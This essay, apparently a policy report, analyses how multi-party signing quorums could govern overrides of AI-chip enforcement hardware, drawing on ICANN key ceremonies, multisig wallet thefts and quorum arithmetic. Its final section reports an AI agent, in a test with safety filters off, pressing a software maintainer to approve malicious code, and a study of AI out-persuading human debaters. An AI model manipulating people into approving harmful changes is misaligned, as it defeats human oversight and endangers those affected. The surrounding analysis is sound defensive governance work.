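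Myasoedov (2020) had objected, with some reason, that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the model. The device still received three smart cards, but the people inserting them were not independent of the operator, so the quorum was much weaker than usual that day. But the officers had agreed to hand over their keys, the board had approved the plan, and anyone could watch the ceremony online. Given the likely alternative, ICANN's choice seems reasonable.

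The current emergency rules go further. If the officers can't attend and there isn't time to wait, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes, provided they film it and produce signed statements. If both sites are out of reach, staff can create a temporary root key elsewhere. In an emergency, then, the operator can bypass the three-of-seven quorum, and the public has to rely on detecting abuse because the quorum no longer prevents it. A dishonest operator would therefore have a reason to declare an emergency.

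### Changing the key

Replacing the root key is slow because computers all over the world must first install the new one. Wessels and Arends recount in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN postponed the first replacement in 2017 and completed it in 2018. The pandemic delayed the second replacement, and ICANN then abandoned a key it had made in 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware.

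ICANN published the current replacement, KSK-2024, in January 2025. A month after it became visible, about 90% of the computers in a Verisign study had accepted it, according to LACNIC. ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems were affected, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

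That planned change took two years from publication to revocation. IANA promises a faster emergency replacement if somebody steals the key, but systems that hadn't yet received the new key would either stop working properly or keep trusting the stolen one. The override of AI enforcement hardware would have the same problem if its chips can accept new signers only through updates that the old signers approve.

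### Thefts from wallets with several signers

Some cryptocurrency wallets release money only when a set number of key holders have signed. The network counts the signatures automatically, and nobody can reverse a payment. A thief who gets enough signatures can take everything at once, much as one valid authorisation could reach every AI chip. In three of the largest thefts, the quorum was much weaker than it looked, even though the cryptography worked as designed.

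Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, required five of nine signers to release funds. In March 2022 thieves took about $620 million. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the signers. A fifth belonged to a separate organisation, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period and never withdrew the permission. Anyone who broke into that one company could therefore reach a quorum. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, so the network's operators had also failed to check its payments.

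Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising any given signer. If the nine signers are independent, the chance of compromising five or more is about 1 in 1,100. If one company controls five of them and protects them all in the same way, the chance is 1 in 10.

The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million in July 2024 from a wallet that needed four of six signatures. One of the four had to come from Liminal, an outside company that WazirX paid to help protect its funds. The signers approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. WazirX and Liminal each blamed the other's systems.

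In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The transaction needed three signatures, and all three signers believed they were approving a routine transfer. They relied on the same wallet software from an outside supplier, which attackers had compromised. The separate devices that held their keys didn't show the transaction in a form they could easily read. Requiring more signatures would have made little difference if every signer had relied on the same software.

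The root key ceremony partly solves this problem, because Verisign can confirm the fingerprint of its request separately from the computer that displays it. But the fingerprint proves only that the file is the one Verisign sent. Signers approving a change to AI hardware would also need to know what the file does, which is much harder to check.

### How far the record can be trusted

American authorities attributed all three thefts to North Korea. The attackers were outsiders who compromised signers or their equipment, so the thefts are weak evidence of how often signers take bribes or collude. The laboratory experiments on pairs are better evidence, despite their small stakes. Much of the information about the thefts comes from the companies involved, which have an interest in blaming a sophisticated enemy or a supplier.

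The thefts don't give a failure rate either. Billion-dollar losses are widely reported, but nobody counts the wallets that held large sums safely for years, or the attacks that failed because one signer refused. Without those counts, three disasters might be out of a hundred valuable wallets or ten thousand.

The root key's record is biased in the other direction because it comes from a single, unusually careful institution. Nobody knows how many people have seriously tried to corrupt that institution. Even if none of its first 57 ceremonies involved misuse, the true rate of misuse could be as high as about 5% per ceremony (at 95% confidence).

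A better estimate is possible for cryptocurrency, because many networks publish each wallet's balance and quorum. Researchers could list every wallet that held more than $10 million on a given date, follow them all for several years and compare the losses at different quorums. They would still have to find out who controls the keys, because a published quorum doesn't show whether one party holds several of them. Ronin, for example, would have been listed as five of nine.

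## Choosing who can override, and how many must agree

Audits, tips and log reviews mostly catch misuse after it has begun. The median fraud in ACFE's 2026 data had lasted 12 months before discovery. Catching an employee who steals a little every month prevents further thefts, but a single wrongful override could do all its harm at once. If signers let a developer train a dangerous model, restoring the rule afterwards won't recall copies of the model. Detection can still deter signers who fear punishment and show which of them to replace. But it comes too late to be the main safeguard, so the approval process has to prevent the misuse.

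### Every power that amounts to an override

Requiring five signatures for a rule change achieves little if a repair technician can remove the same rule alone. Designers should first list every power to change, suspend or lift the rules the hardware enforces. The table lists the main ones in the published proposals.

| Power | Who might hold it | What misuse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the rules | Signers of firmware updates | Loosen or tighten the limits on every device |
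| Changing a number in the rules | Signers or an expert panel | Allow larger training runs, or block ordinary ones |
| Extending old rules | A share of the signers | Keep looser rules in force after everyone has agreed on stricter ones |
| Replacing signers or their keys | Signers, factory staff | Give someone else control of all later decisions |
| Issuing operating licences | One or more governments | Favour one user, or shut down another |
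| Granting exemptions | Authorities, auditors | Allow computation that the rules would block |
| Confirming a chip's location | Operators of trusted servers | Disable one owner's chips, or approve a forbidden site |
| Repair | Technicians | Disguise tampering as maintenance |
| Manufacture | Factory and testing staff | Produce devices that accept the wrong signatures |

Some of these powers are easy to overlook. In one proposal, a chip works fully only if it can confirm it is near a trusted server. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the server could shut down a particular chip by not answering it. They suggest hiding the chip's identity from the server and letting chips rely on servers in several countries.

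Auditors could also have the power to override a limit. A FLOP limit has to count any earlier computation that a training run builds on, so Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor certify that data from outside the cluster is human-made. A false certification would in effect raise the limit. Petrie and colleagues also consider permanent exemptions for particular workloads, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards. They warn that people may discover a model's dangers long after its release, when nobody can withdraw the exemption. A permanent exemption should need at least as many signatures as a rule change.

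Changing a compute threshold can matter as much as changing a rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a compute threshold. Better algorithms would make any fixed threshold out of date, so the paper suggests that an expert panel revise it regularly. It recommends that regulators be able to act quickly, and cites the European Commission's power to update the thresholds in the EU AI Act without full approval from Parliament. Crossing the threshold in that law brings extra legal duties, whereas a threshold on enforcement hardware would determine which computations can run at all. The panel would therefore need the same safeguards as the signers.

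Aarne and Petrie would have the factory put the signers' public keys into each device during assembly, so the factory also affects who can override. They propose locking the production machines to the approved design, so that any change needs the consent of an international body's representative. They would also assign finished devices to buyers at random, so that someone who has produced a bad batch can't arrange to buy it.

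Some keys may be too hard to replace. Ansari reports that in the design with thousands of small security blocks, the public keys are wired permanently into the chip. This prevents an intruder from swapping them, but it also prevents the signers from replacing them if someone steals a matching private key. A chip may also have its own private key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

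The easiest route determines how secure the whole system is. Suppose a quorum has a 1 in 30,000 chance of approving a corrupt rule change, but a lone technician with a 5% chance of being corrupt could make the same change during a repair. The chance that at least one route is open is about 5%, and adding signers to the quorum won't change that. Requiring a second technician from a different employer would cut the repair risk to 0.25%, if their chances of being corrupt are independent.

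### Halting and releasing computation

Petrie and Aarne suggest different quorums for different changes, such as a supermajority for updating the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. Whether the signers are halting computation or releasing it matters even more. If they halt a data centre by mistake, it loses money and may interrupt important services, but it can start again, whereas the result of mistakenly releasing a dangerous training run may be permanent.

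A suspicion that justifies a short halt may not justify a long one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous run would cause £10 billion of harm and that halting a data centre costs £20 million a day. If investigators need one day to find out whether a suspicious run is dangerous, a halt is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds about 0.2%. If they need 100 days, the halt costs £2 billion, and the chance has to exceed 20%.

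The rules could therefore let a small quorum, say two of nine signers, order a one-day halt that ends automatically. Extending the halt could require five signatures, and lifting a rule to let the run go ahead could require five or more. The rules should also stop the same two signers from ordering one short halt after another.

The hardware makes quick halts difficult. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block a stop signal, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. If every licence lasts three months, a halt could take three months to work. Daily licences would allow much faster halts, but a chip kept off the internet for security would need a new one delivered every day. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that licences can get in without secrets getting out.

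Signers can't give careful thought to thousands of licences a day. They could approve a long-term permission and let an automated service issue the daily licences. A small quorum could suspend those licences. The service would have to go on the list of override powers, because a fault in it could stop every chip.

Signers can also halt computation by refusing to sign. If a renewal needs *k* of *n* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 signers can block it. When seven of nine must approve, three can shut everything down. Requiring more signatures to release computation therefore lets fewer people halt it, unless the rules treat renewals separately.

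In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every signer must approve new rules, but a smaller share, such as a majority, can extend existing ones. This prevents one signer from shutting down the system, but after everyone has agreed on stricter rules, a few signers could secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in their own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder. Chips could also report which version of the rules they are running, although an owner could claim to have lost some chips. Another option is to keep each signer's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this device to further research.

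Designers can also reduce the harm of a wrongful halt. Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights. It would apply whenever a licence or update expires, and would still allow small computations and approved models. Ansari describes a simpler proposal from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. A baseline would make shutdowns less damaging and the threat of one less effective. But its guarantees are valuable because nobody can take them away, and for the same reason nobody can force owners to fix a loophole in it.

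### How many signers

The effect of different quorums is easy to calculate if signers are corruptible independently of each other. Let *p* be the chance that a given signer is corruptible. The chance that at least *k* of *n* are corruptible is

the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every *i* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signers from *n*.

Suppose *p*, the chance that a signer is corruptible, is 5%, the rate that the operator of the internet's root key assumes for its trusted staff. Three signers form three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two are corruptible is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95. Adding the chance that all three are, 0.05³, gives 0.7%. The table compares several quorums, with each signer assumed to be reachable 90% of the time. All the figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rates.

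| Quorum | Corruptible signers can approve on their own | Corruptible signers can block | Enough signers are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 99.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.000003% | 0.8% | 94.7% |
| 9 of 9 | practically 0% | 37% | 38.7% |

On these assumptions, 5 of 9 is better than 2 of 3 in every respect. Requiring all nine makes a corrupt approval almost impossible, but there is a 37% chance that at least one signer is corruptible and could block every approval. At least one signer would also be unreachable 61% of the time. Seven of nine is a reasonable choice for a rare and irreversible decision that can wait a few days, but a poor one for an urgent repair.

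The results depend heavily on *p*, and an adversary can raise it by targeting the weakest signers. If *p* rises from 5% to 20%, the 5-of-9 failure rate rises almost 600-fold, from 0.003% to 2%. Adding signers helps much less if the extra ones are easier to corrupt, so an operator that can find only five good candidates shouldn't appoint nine.

### When one event reaches every signer

Assuming that insiders turn corrupt independently is optimistic. In ACFE's data, 49% of the frauds had two or more perpetrators, and 31% had three or more. If few people were corruptible and each turned to fraud independently, large groups would be much rarer. Some of the accomplices were suppliers or customers, and ACFE asked examiners about their largest cases, which probably over-represents groups. Even so, the data are consistent with corrupt insiders recruiting others.

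Signers can also fail together without colluding, as happened when thieves compromised the software that all three of Bybit's signers relied on. A government could issue the same secret order to every signer in its territory. A mathematical advance could break all their keys at once, which is why Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Their sample code for checking an update accepts only known signers and counts each one once, but it can't detect whether two signers have the same boss.

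Suppose all nine signers belong to the same institution, and there is a 1% chance that somebody has compromised it. A quorum of 5 of 9 then fails about 1% of the time, roughly 300 times as often as before. Raising the quorum to seven, or even nine, would hardly help, because the same event compromises every signer.

A better arrangement divides the nine among three institutions and requires two of the three signers in at least two institutions. Suppose each institution has its own independent 1% chance of being compromised. An institution fails if this happens or if two of its signers are corruptible, which gives

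0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725 ≈ 1.7%.

The chance that at least two of the three institutions fail is about 0.09%, one-eleventh of the risk with a single institution. Enough signers would still be reachable 99.8% of the time. Petrie and Aarne's update process allows approval rules more complex than a simple count, so the hardware could in principle check this rule.

Dividing the quorum among institutions means an adversary needs only four corrupt signers, two in each of two institutions, instead of five. If institutions could never be compromised as a whole, the divided quorum would fail 0.016% of the time, compared with 0.003% for an ordinary 5 of 9. This extra risk from individuals is small next to the protection against a compromised institution. But the benefit again depends on the institutions being independent. A 0.1% chance that one event compromises all three would roughly double the total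 risk, to 0.19%. The institutions should therefore have separate software, technical advisers and premises, and preferably be in different countries.

### Institutions with opposed interests

Signers from separate institutions may still share the same incentives. A chip manufacturer, a cloud provider and an AI developer, for example, may all earn more when the rules are looser. The signers should include an institution that would suffer from a wrongful release and one that would suffer from a wrongful halt. A safety regulator, a body representing chip owners and a foreign inspectorate would be a better combination. Who appoints and pays the signers also matters, as it does with auditors.

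Choosing approvers with opposed interests doesn't guarantee honest decisions, because two rivals may each approve an exemption for the other and leave everyone else to bear the risk. An institution with nothing to gain from such a trade is therefore a valuable approver, even if it has less technical knowledge than the others.

For an international agreement, the proposals mostly have governments sign. Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences that could need a signature from any one government in a group, from a majority or from all of them. Aarne and Petrie note that if a licence from any one major state is enough, disabling a chip effectively requires all of those states to refuse. This protects chip owners from a hostile government, but it also lets a friendly one license anything the owners want to do. If every government must sign, any one of them can shut the chip down by refusing.

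Aarne and Petrie prefer that a small group of major states or blocs approve changes to the rules unanimously. Smaller states could share one vote. Unanimity makes it hard for one country to impose its political goals on the others, but new restrictions have to wait until the government least worried about the risk agrees. A larger group will usually include one that is even less worried, and will take longer to agree.

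The alternative is a vote, perhaps with more votes for larger states and some for multinational companies. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block a change alone, so that the others can't collude against it. They give this number as *n* − *k*, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass a change, but it should be one higher. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with 33 can't block it, because the others have exactly 67.

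This creates a conflict with fair representation. At a threshold of 67, a state needs 34 votes for a veto, so only two states can have one. At 68, three states could each hold the 33 votes they need, leaving one vote for the rest of the world. The threshold would have to rise to 81 to give three states a veto and leave 40 votes for everyone else.

Governments also have to trust the device that counts the signatures. If they can't agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a security processor to the same specification. The device would lock down if the two processors gave different results, so neither bloc could use a hidden weakness in its own. Other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trust, perhaps one bloc's inside the other's. Duplication might raise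 the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, and a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

None of these voting schemes is close to use. In April 2026, Ansari classed multi-party control of training runs as "speculative", his lowest category and a step below hardware off-switches. He found no prototype and listed four open problems: how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do when one doesn't respond, and how much delay their approval would add.

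Delay is probably the easiest problem to deal with. A wait of a few days is tolerable before a training run that lasts months, but not before an emergency repair. Unresponsive signatories are harder. If silence counts as refusal, a government can block a decision without defending its choice, and an attacker can block one by cutting off a government's communications. If silence counts as consent, the same attack can produce an approval. For a release, silence should count as refusal, because waiting usually does less harm than a wrongful approval. For renewing rules that everyone has already accepted, a majority's signatures could be enough.

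### Is every override a backdoor?

Some critics would reject all of these arrangements because they consider any override a backdoor, a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019), a paper on official access to locked devices, gives the simplest form of the argument, which is that letting in somebody other than the owner makes a system less secure because that person may be less trustworthy.

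The objection has a long history in disputes about encryption. According to *Influencing Software Usage*, the US government in the 1990s promoted key recovery, or key escrow, which lets certain parties recover a user's secret encryption key in certain circumstances. The government described this as a balance between privacy and the needs of police and intelligence agencies, and said that people would be free to use other encryption. But it also hoped to spread key recovery by getting it built into telephones and web browsers, and it restricted exports of strong encryption without key recovery. Some critics feared that a ban on other encryption would follow.

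Cryptographers have written about this subject repeatedly. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), on the risks of scanning files on people's own devices, cites *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) and a 1997 report on the risks of key recovery, both by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues. The subtitle of the 2015 paper, "Mandating Insecurity by Requiring Government Access to All Data and Communications", summarises the objection.

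Enforcement hardware could spread in a similar way. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could create demand for it by including security features in export controls, and later require it for certain uses. The first chips might only verify claims about how people use them. Because their firmware can change, owners would have good reason to ask whether a later update could make the chips enforce rules.

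An override adds risk, as its critics say, and no quorum can remove that risk entirely. But a thief with a stolen recovery key can read messages unnoticed, whereas a change to the rules has to reach the chips, where owners and inspectors can examine it. Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to check the whole design for hidden means of surveillance or control. Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and exclude personal devices, so most people would never own a device with an override. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* seeks a comparable compromise for locked devices, making access fully visible to the public and its social cost too high for governments to use it for mass surveillance.

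Openness only partly solves the problem. The guarantee processor can read whatever enters or leaves the AI chip, so signers who can install any firmware could install a version that copies a developer's secrets. Permanent hardware limits on what an update can do could prevent this, but Petrie and Aarne point out that they would make the rules harder to adapt later. An exemption for a single user could also stay secret, unless the chips accept only changes that the signers have published.

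A more radical answer is to build hardware that verifies but never enforces. Owners could then decide whether to install an update, and no foreign government could switch off their chips. Aarne and Petrie think that an international agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one based on enforcement. If one country broke it, the others could respond at once with their own unrestricted chips. With enforcement, a country that had secretly removed the restrictions on its chips could build a lead while its rivals were still working out how to remove theirs.

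Verification is less useful against a group that doesn't mind being caught, or when a violation could cause a catastrophe before anyone can respond. Aarne and Petrie don't currently find it particularly plausible that a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours. Unless this becomes more plausible, an override that can disable other people's chips is hard to justify where verification and ordinary penalties would be enough.

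### Vetoes and cartels

Even under honest approval rules, signers can abuse their right to refuse. If all of them must agree to keep the chips running, each can demand concessions in return for a signature. Letting a majority extend the existing rules takes this power away from any single signer. But Aarne and Petrie observe that in a group of three, two can still threaten to withhold the extension unless the third gives them what they want.

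They also consider the case for keeping the veto. Advanced AI could affect everyone, so it may be reasonable for research to continue only while all the major powers consent. The veto would be much less dangerous if it applied only to chips for AI research, so that hospitals and other users of existing models could carry on. But a country that has fallen behind could still use it to stop the leaders for reasons unrelated to safety.

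Signers could also form a cartel, approving each other's requests and using the rules against outsiders. They could refuse to admit new signers, or slow down a type of chip that only one rival uses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that other states might collude to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Ideally, the hardware would reject any rule that favours particular countries, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can define such favouritism precisely enough for a computer to check.

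Less ambitious protections are easier to build. Signers could be required to publish every rule and exemption with their reasons, and changing the list of signers could require more approvals than an ordinary update. States that can make advanced chips already have some protection, because they can leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the restrictions. States that have to import their chips can't, so they have the most to gain from a shared vote among the signers.

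## Running and testing the override

Even well-chosen signers can approve a request without reading it, or find in a crisis that nobody remembers the procedure. No override of AI enforcement hardware exists yet, so designers will have to borrow from related systems and set many time limits by judgement.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a national weather service wants to train a forecasting model that needs twice the computation the rules allow. It asks nine signers, five of whom must agree, to raise the limit on 2,000 of its chips for 30 days.

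The request begins with a statement that a non-specialist can read, listing the chips, the current and proposed limits, the dates, the reason, and the worst that could happen if the reason were false. But in Petrie and Aarne's sample code, each signature covers the fingerprint of the firmware file, not the statement. A signer could therefore read an honest statement and approve a file that does something else, a mistake similar to the one Bybit's signers made.

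To reduce this risk, ordinary requests could change only a short list of numbers that each signer's own device can display, such as the FLOP limit. Changes to the program itself would need a longer review. Two teams could independently build the file from its source code and check that the fingerprints match.

Each signer checks the request with their own institution's advisers and equipment, then records a decision and a reason before seeing anyone else's. The form could also ask for the number of chips and the end date given in the file, because a signer who has only skimmed the statement may get them wrong.

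If five signers approve, a waiting period of perhaps 14 days begins. The operator notifies every signer, every participating government and a body that represents chip owners. The chips should enforce the wait, because otherwise the five signers could ignore it. To enforce it, the chips need a publication date that the signers can't fake. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a public blockchain, a shared record kept by many independent computers, to prove that training data existed by a certain time. The same method could prove when the operator published an override.

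During the wait, any two signers can send the request back to all nine for a fresh decision, with their objection attached. They can do this only once per request, so that they can't block it forever. A signer can also withdraw an approval, for example if they gave it under threat or have since discovered a deception. Governments and chip owners can object publicly but can't stop the request.

Before the change takes effect, the operator publishes a log entry with the file's fingerprint, each signer's decision and reason, and the end date. The chips on the list then install the change if the file has enough signatures and the waiting period is over. Afterwards, an inspector checks which rules are running on a random sample of chips, including some that weren't on the list.

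A log can still omit a secret approval. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves somebody approved an update, but that proving a signer did not approve another one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the signer's key. Secret approvals matter much less if chips reject any change that lacks proof of publication.

The override file should contain both the temporary limit and the ordinary one, and the chip should switch to the ordinary limit on the end date. If the file simply expired, the chips would lock down or fall back on the baseline rules, and the weather service would lose its ordinary limit. Reinstalling the earlier file may not work either. Aarne and Petrie generally assume that devices refuse to reinstall earlier versions, because an owner could otherwise report having the latest rules and then secretly go back to looser ones.

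The chip needs a secure clock for this because, as Petrie and Aarne warn, the owner of a device that counts its own operating cycles could leave it idle and save up the permitted time. If the signers tighten the ordinary rules during the 30 days, the next operating licence can require the newer version, because each licence can specify the oldest version it allows. Expiry prevents the weather service from starting another large training run but can't undo the first.

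### What an emergency can shorten

A faulty update might lock the chips that run a hospital's diagnostic system, and the hospital can't wait 14 days. The signers can prepare by reviewing and publishing a few emergency files in advance, such as one that restores the last working rules. These files would already have gone through the full waiting period, so in a crisis the signers would only have to decide whether to activate one. The table gives illustrative time limits.

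| Step | Ordinary request | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Readable statement | Full statement and technical report | One page |
| Check by each signer | Up to 7 days | A few hours |
| Waiting period | 14 days | None, if the file has already been through it |
| Notice to all parties | At the start of the wait | Immediately |
| Objection by two signers | Sends the request back for a new decision | Suspends the change, even after it takes effect |
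| Log entry | Before the change takes effect | Before the change takes effect |
| Return to the old rules | On the date in the request | Within 3 days |

The signers should never skip the full quorum, their separate checks, the log entry or the expiry date. They should be independent of the operator, unlike ICANN's stand-ins in 2020. An emergency file should never permit a new kind of training run, because that can wait for the ordinary procedure.

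### Terms, alternates and vetting

Signers could serve three-year terms, with each of three institutions replacing one of its three signers every year. Someone who gained control of appointments at two institutions would then need two rounds of replacements to install two signers at each, instead of the one round needed if all terms ended together. The case for staggering terms is inferred from this arithmetic. Staggering also ensures that experienced signers are always in office. The evidence that rotation breaks up corrupt relationships partly applies here, but it is weaker for a bribe that buys a single approval.

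Each signer could have a trained alternate. ICANN's difficulties in 2020 are direct evidence that a quorum can fail because people can't travel, though they are one organisation's experience and not a trial. Alternates living near the signing site could have helped.

Alternates also give an adversary more people to corrupt. If 5% of people are corruptible and an adversary can use either a signer or their alternate, the chance of a corrupt 5-of-9 quorum rises from 0.003% to about 0.08%. Alternates add little availability to a quorum of this size, which already has enough signers 99.9% of the time if each is reachable 90% of the time. For a 7-of-9 quorum, they raise availability from 94.7% to about 99.99%, and a corrupt quorum remains extremely unlikely. Alternates are most useful for larger quorums. The chips must never count a signer and their alternate as two approvals.

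Requiring two weeks' leave a year, without system access, would give the alternates practice. The evidence on mandatory leave is limited, and it applies less well to signers, because a signer who has sold one approval may have nothing to keep covering up afterwards. It applies better to the staff who run the log or prepare requests, since they might have to keep altering records.

More than one body should vet the signers, preferably in different countries, so that no government can approve its own agents alone. The figures on continuous evaluation support checking a small group thoroughly, but the benefit of using several bodies is only an inference. If two bodies each missed 30% of serious problems independently, 9% would get past both. If they relied on the same records, the second would add little. Each body would also hold a file on the signers' debts and families, which a blackmailer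 would want, so the bodies should share their conclusions but not the files.

The case for a reporting channel applies fairly well to signers, who also have colleagues who may notice something wrong. The channel should sit outside the signers' institutions because a senior colleague might control an internal one, though this is an inference. It should accept reports from assistants and technicians, and from signers who are being threatened.

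### Why rare use weakens habits

If the override receives one request a year, a signer may handle only three in a term. Between requests, people forget steps, equipment fails and telephone numbers change. ICANN's staff often depart from their script even though they hold a ceremony about four times a year, so people who practise less would probably do worse. This is an inference, since the two groups do different work.

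Signers may also become careless because they almost never see a bad request. Judges' reviews of police applications for search warrants show how this could happen. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) covered more than 33,000 warrants in Utah, according to KSL NewsRadio. Judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. De Figueiredo reports a median review time of three minutes, and one application in ten took a minute or less from opening to approval.

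The police may mostly submit sound applications, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that the judges were careless. The review times are more worrying. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), de Figueiredo says judges spent hardly any longer on long applications than on short ones, which suggests that they weren't reading the applications properly.

These judges had plenty of practice, so their experience suggests that practice alone won't keep reviewers careful if they nearly always approve. It doesn't show what happens when people rarely do a task. Override signers need both regular practice at the procedure and regular experience of finding problems.

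### Drills, surprise audits and planted requests

Every three months, the operator could run a drill that takes a harmless request through the whole procedure on chips reserved for testing. The operator should make some drills difficult, for example by declaring one institution unreachable or calling the signers at night. The operator can learn from drills whether people can carry out the procedure and how long it takes, but little about whether signers would refuse a bad request, because everyone knows it is a drill.

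Surprise audits check what people do between drills. Inspectors can check whether the signing devices are where they should be and whether the chips' rules match the log. Ansari classes physical inspections as deployable now, but says they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Staff should know that audits will happen but not when, since Olken's Indonesian audits worked because officials knew they were coming.

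The operator has to plant improper requests to find out whether signers refuse them. One request might list more chips than its statement mentions, and another might give no end date. Greitzer and Ferryman describe a similar method, called injection testing, in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*. Researchers add known cases to real data because they rarely have enough confirmed insiders to test a detection tool.

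Greitzer and Ferryman's demonstration shows how hard it is to make a planted case realistic. They added writing by six notorious people, including the spy Aldrich Ames and the eighteenth-century traitor Benedict Arnold, to emails from 167 senders. A program that scored personality from word use ranked all six highest for neuroticism. But Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge that the added texts differed from the emails in format and period. The program may therefore have partly detected old or unusual prose. Signers could also learn to spot a test by its style, so planted requests should copy the wording and timing of real ones.

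Before each test, the testers should give a sealed description of it to several institutions, any of which can stop the request during the waiting period. The sealed description prevents anyone caught with a corrupt request from claiming afterwards that it was a test. Some of the test requests should be legitimate, because otherwise a signer who refuses everything would get a perfect score. A first mistake should lead to retraining, not punishment.

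The operator should publish the share of planted faults that signers catch, not just the number of drills it holds. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022), by INSA, an American association for intelligence and national security organisations, warns against counting activities, such as record checks, that don't help anyone make decisions. In INSA's informal survey, only 32% of respondents said they could determine whether their programme was effective.

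### What 30 refusals prove

Suppose the testers plant 30 improper requests and the signers refuse them all. If the true chance that the quorum approves such a request is *f*, the chance of 30 refusals in a row is

(1 − *f*)³⁰.

This equals 5% when *f* is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the quorum could still approve up to about one improper request in ten. If it approved one of the 30, the upper limit would rise to about 15%.

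| Planted requests, all refused | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3% | Over 8 years |
| 299 | 1% | 25 years |

Testing more often would shorten these times, but it would also change the signers' behaviour. If half of all requests are tests, signers will be more alert than if they expect one bad request in a thousand. This improves security while the tests continue, but the results won't show how the signers would behave without them.

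The operator could instead calculate the risk from each signer's record. If each of the nine refused all 30 requests, each could still have a failure rate as high as 9.5%. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that five or more would approve the same bad request would be about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400. But one misleading statement could deceive them all, so the operator shouldn't rely on this lower figure. The 9.5% limit for the whole quorum doesn't assume independent mistakes.

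Both figures apply only to the kinds of improper request that the testers thought of, and they measure carelessness much better than corruption.

### Warning signs

Approvals that arrive too quickly are the easiest sign to measure. At 250 words a minute, a 4,000-word statement takes 16 minutes to read, so a signer who approves it after three minutes can't have read it all. The operator can also compare signers' review times. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the warrant study found substantial differences in review times between judges. A fast signer may simply be experienced, so the operator should check whether that person also misses more planted faults.

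A dominant signer is harder to recognise. The others might wait for that person's decision, repeat the same reasons, or change their minds after a private call. Separate voting should prevent this, so several approvals within minutes of one signer's decision suggest that people are sharing their votes. The operator could then ask an outside reviewer to interview each signer alone.

Repeated emergencies may mean that somebody is using the faster route to avoid scrutiny, or that badly written rules keep blocking legitimate work. People who took no part in the decision should review every emergency within two weeks. After a third emergency in one year, the operator could close the emergency route for releases until the reviewers have found the cause, while keeping short halts available. Frequent renewals of a 30-day exemption need similar attention, because they can make it permanent in practice.

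### Pressure from AI systems

An AI system, or a person using one, could also try to talk signers into approving a request. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted the views of online survey participants more than elite debaters did, even after the debaters were coached. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. The study did not test persuasion on trained signers.

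In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an AI agent with internet access on and some safety filters off. During the test, the agent pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Signers should therefore receive each request as a single written statement with a length limit, and not discuss it in live chat with the requester. They should report any attempt to contact them privately about a request. If signers use AI tools to check the file, the institutions should choose tools from different developers, so one faulty or manipulated system can't mislead the whole quorum.
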